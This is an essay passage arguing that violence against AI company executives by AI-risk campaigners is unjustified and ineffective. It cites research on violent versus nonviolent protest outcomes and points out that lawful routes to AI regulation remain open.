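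Many people accept the first premise, and some AI researchers believe the second, but the third is false. Companies have far more lobbyists than their critics and easier access to officials, yet they lost the fight over the state-law moratorium and failed to stop California and New York from enacting frontier AI laws. Ruth hasn't got her testing rule, but she still has lawful ways to pursue it.

The conclusion wouldn't follow even if every channel were closed. Defensive force has to be able to prevent the harm, and an attack on one executive would not stop the company or its rivals from training models. Such an attack could easily kill or injure the executive, relatives, guards or neighbours. It would also make work harder for people trying to improve safety inside the company.

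The same reasoning would also permit violence by the other side, because it lets each person use force based on their own forecast, and so protects nobody. Someone convinced that AI will soon cure cancer could claim that campaigners for a pause are condemning millions of patients to death, and attack them to defend those patients.

Wasow also cites research by Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth, who found that violent campaigns around the world succeeded about 26% of the time and nonviolent ones about 53%. Most of those campaigns aimed to overthrow a government or end an occupation, and violent ones may have faced harsher opponents, so the figures don't show how likely AI campaigners are to succeed.

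Violent protest has sometimes succeeded. The sociologist William Gamson found that American protest groups that used violence were more successful than others, though he suggested that violence might work only when the public was willing to excuse it. Other researchers found that riots sometimes led to higher welfare spending. Wasow responds that violence may win concessions from officials while also increasing public demand for repression. Those cases mostly involved mass unrest over poverty or racism, which is very different from one person attacking a house. When most voters already support a cause, it also benefits less from the attention that violence brings, and a backlash can do it more harm.

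Evidence that violence fails may not deter everyone. Feinberg and colleagues, quoted in PsyPost's *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support* (2020), point out that activists who think change is largely impossible may take extreme action to express themselves, without considering its long-term effects. Such activists may respond better to proof that a lawful route can still work.
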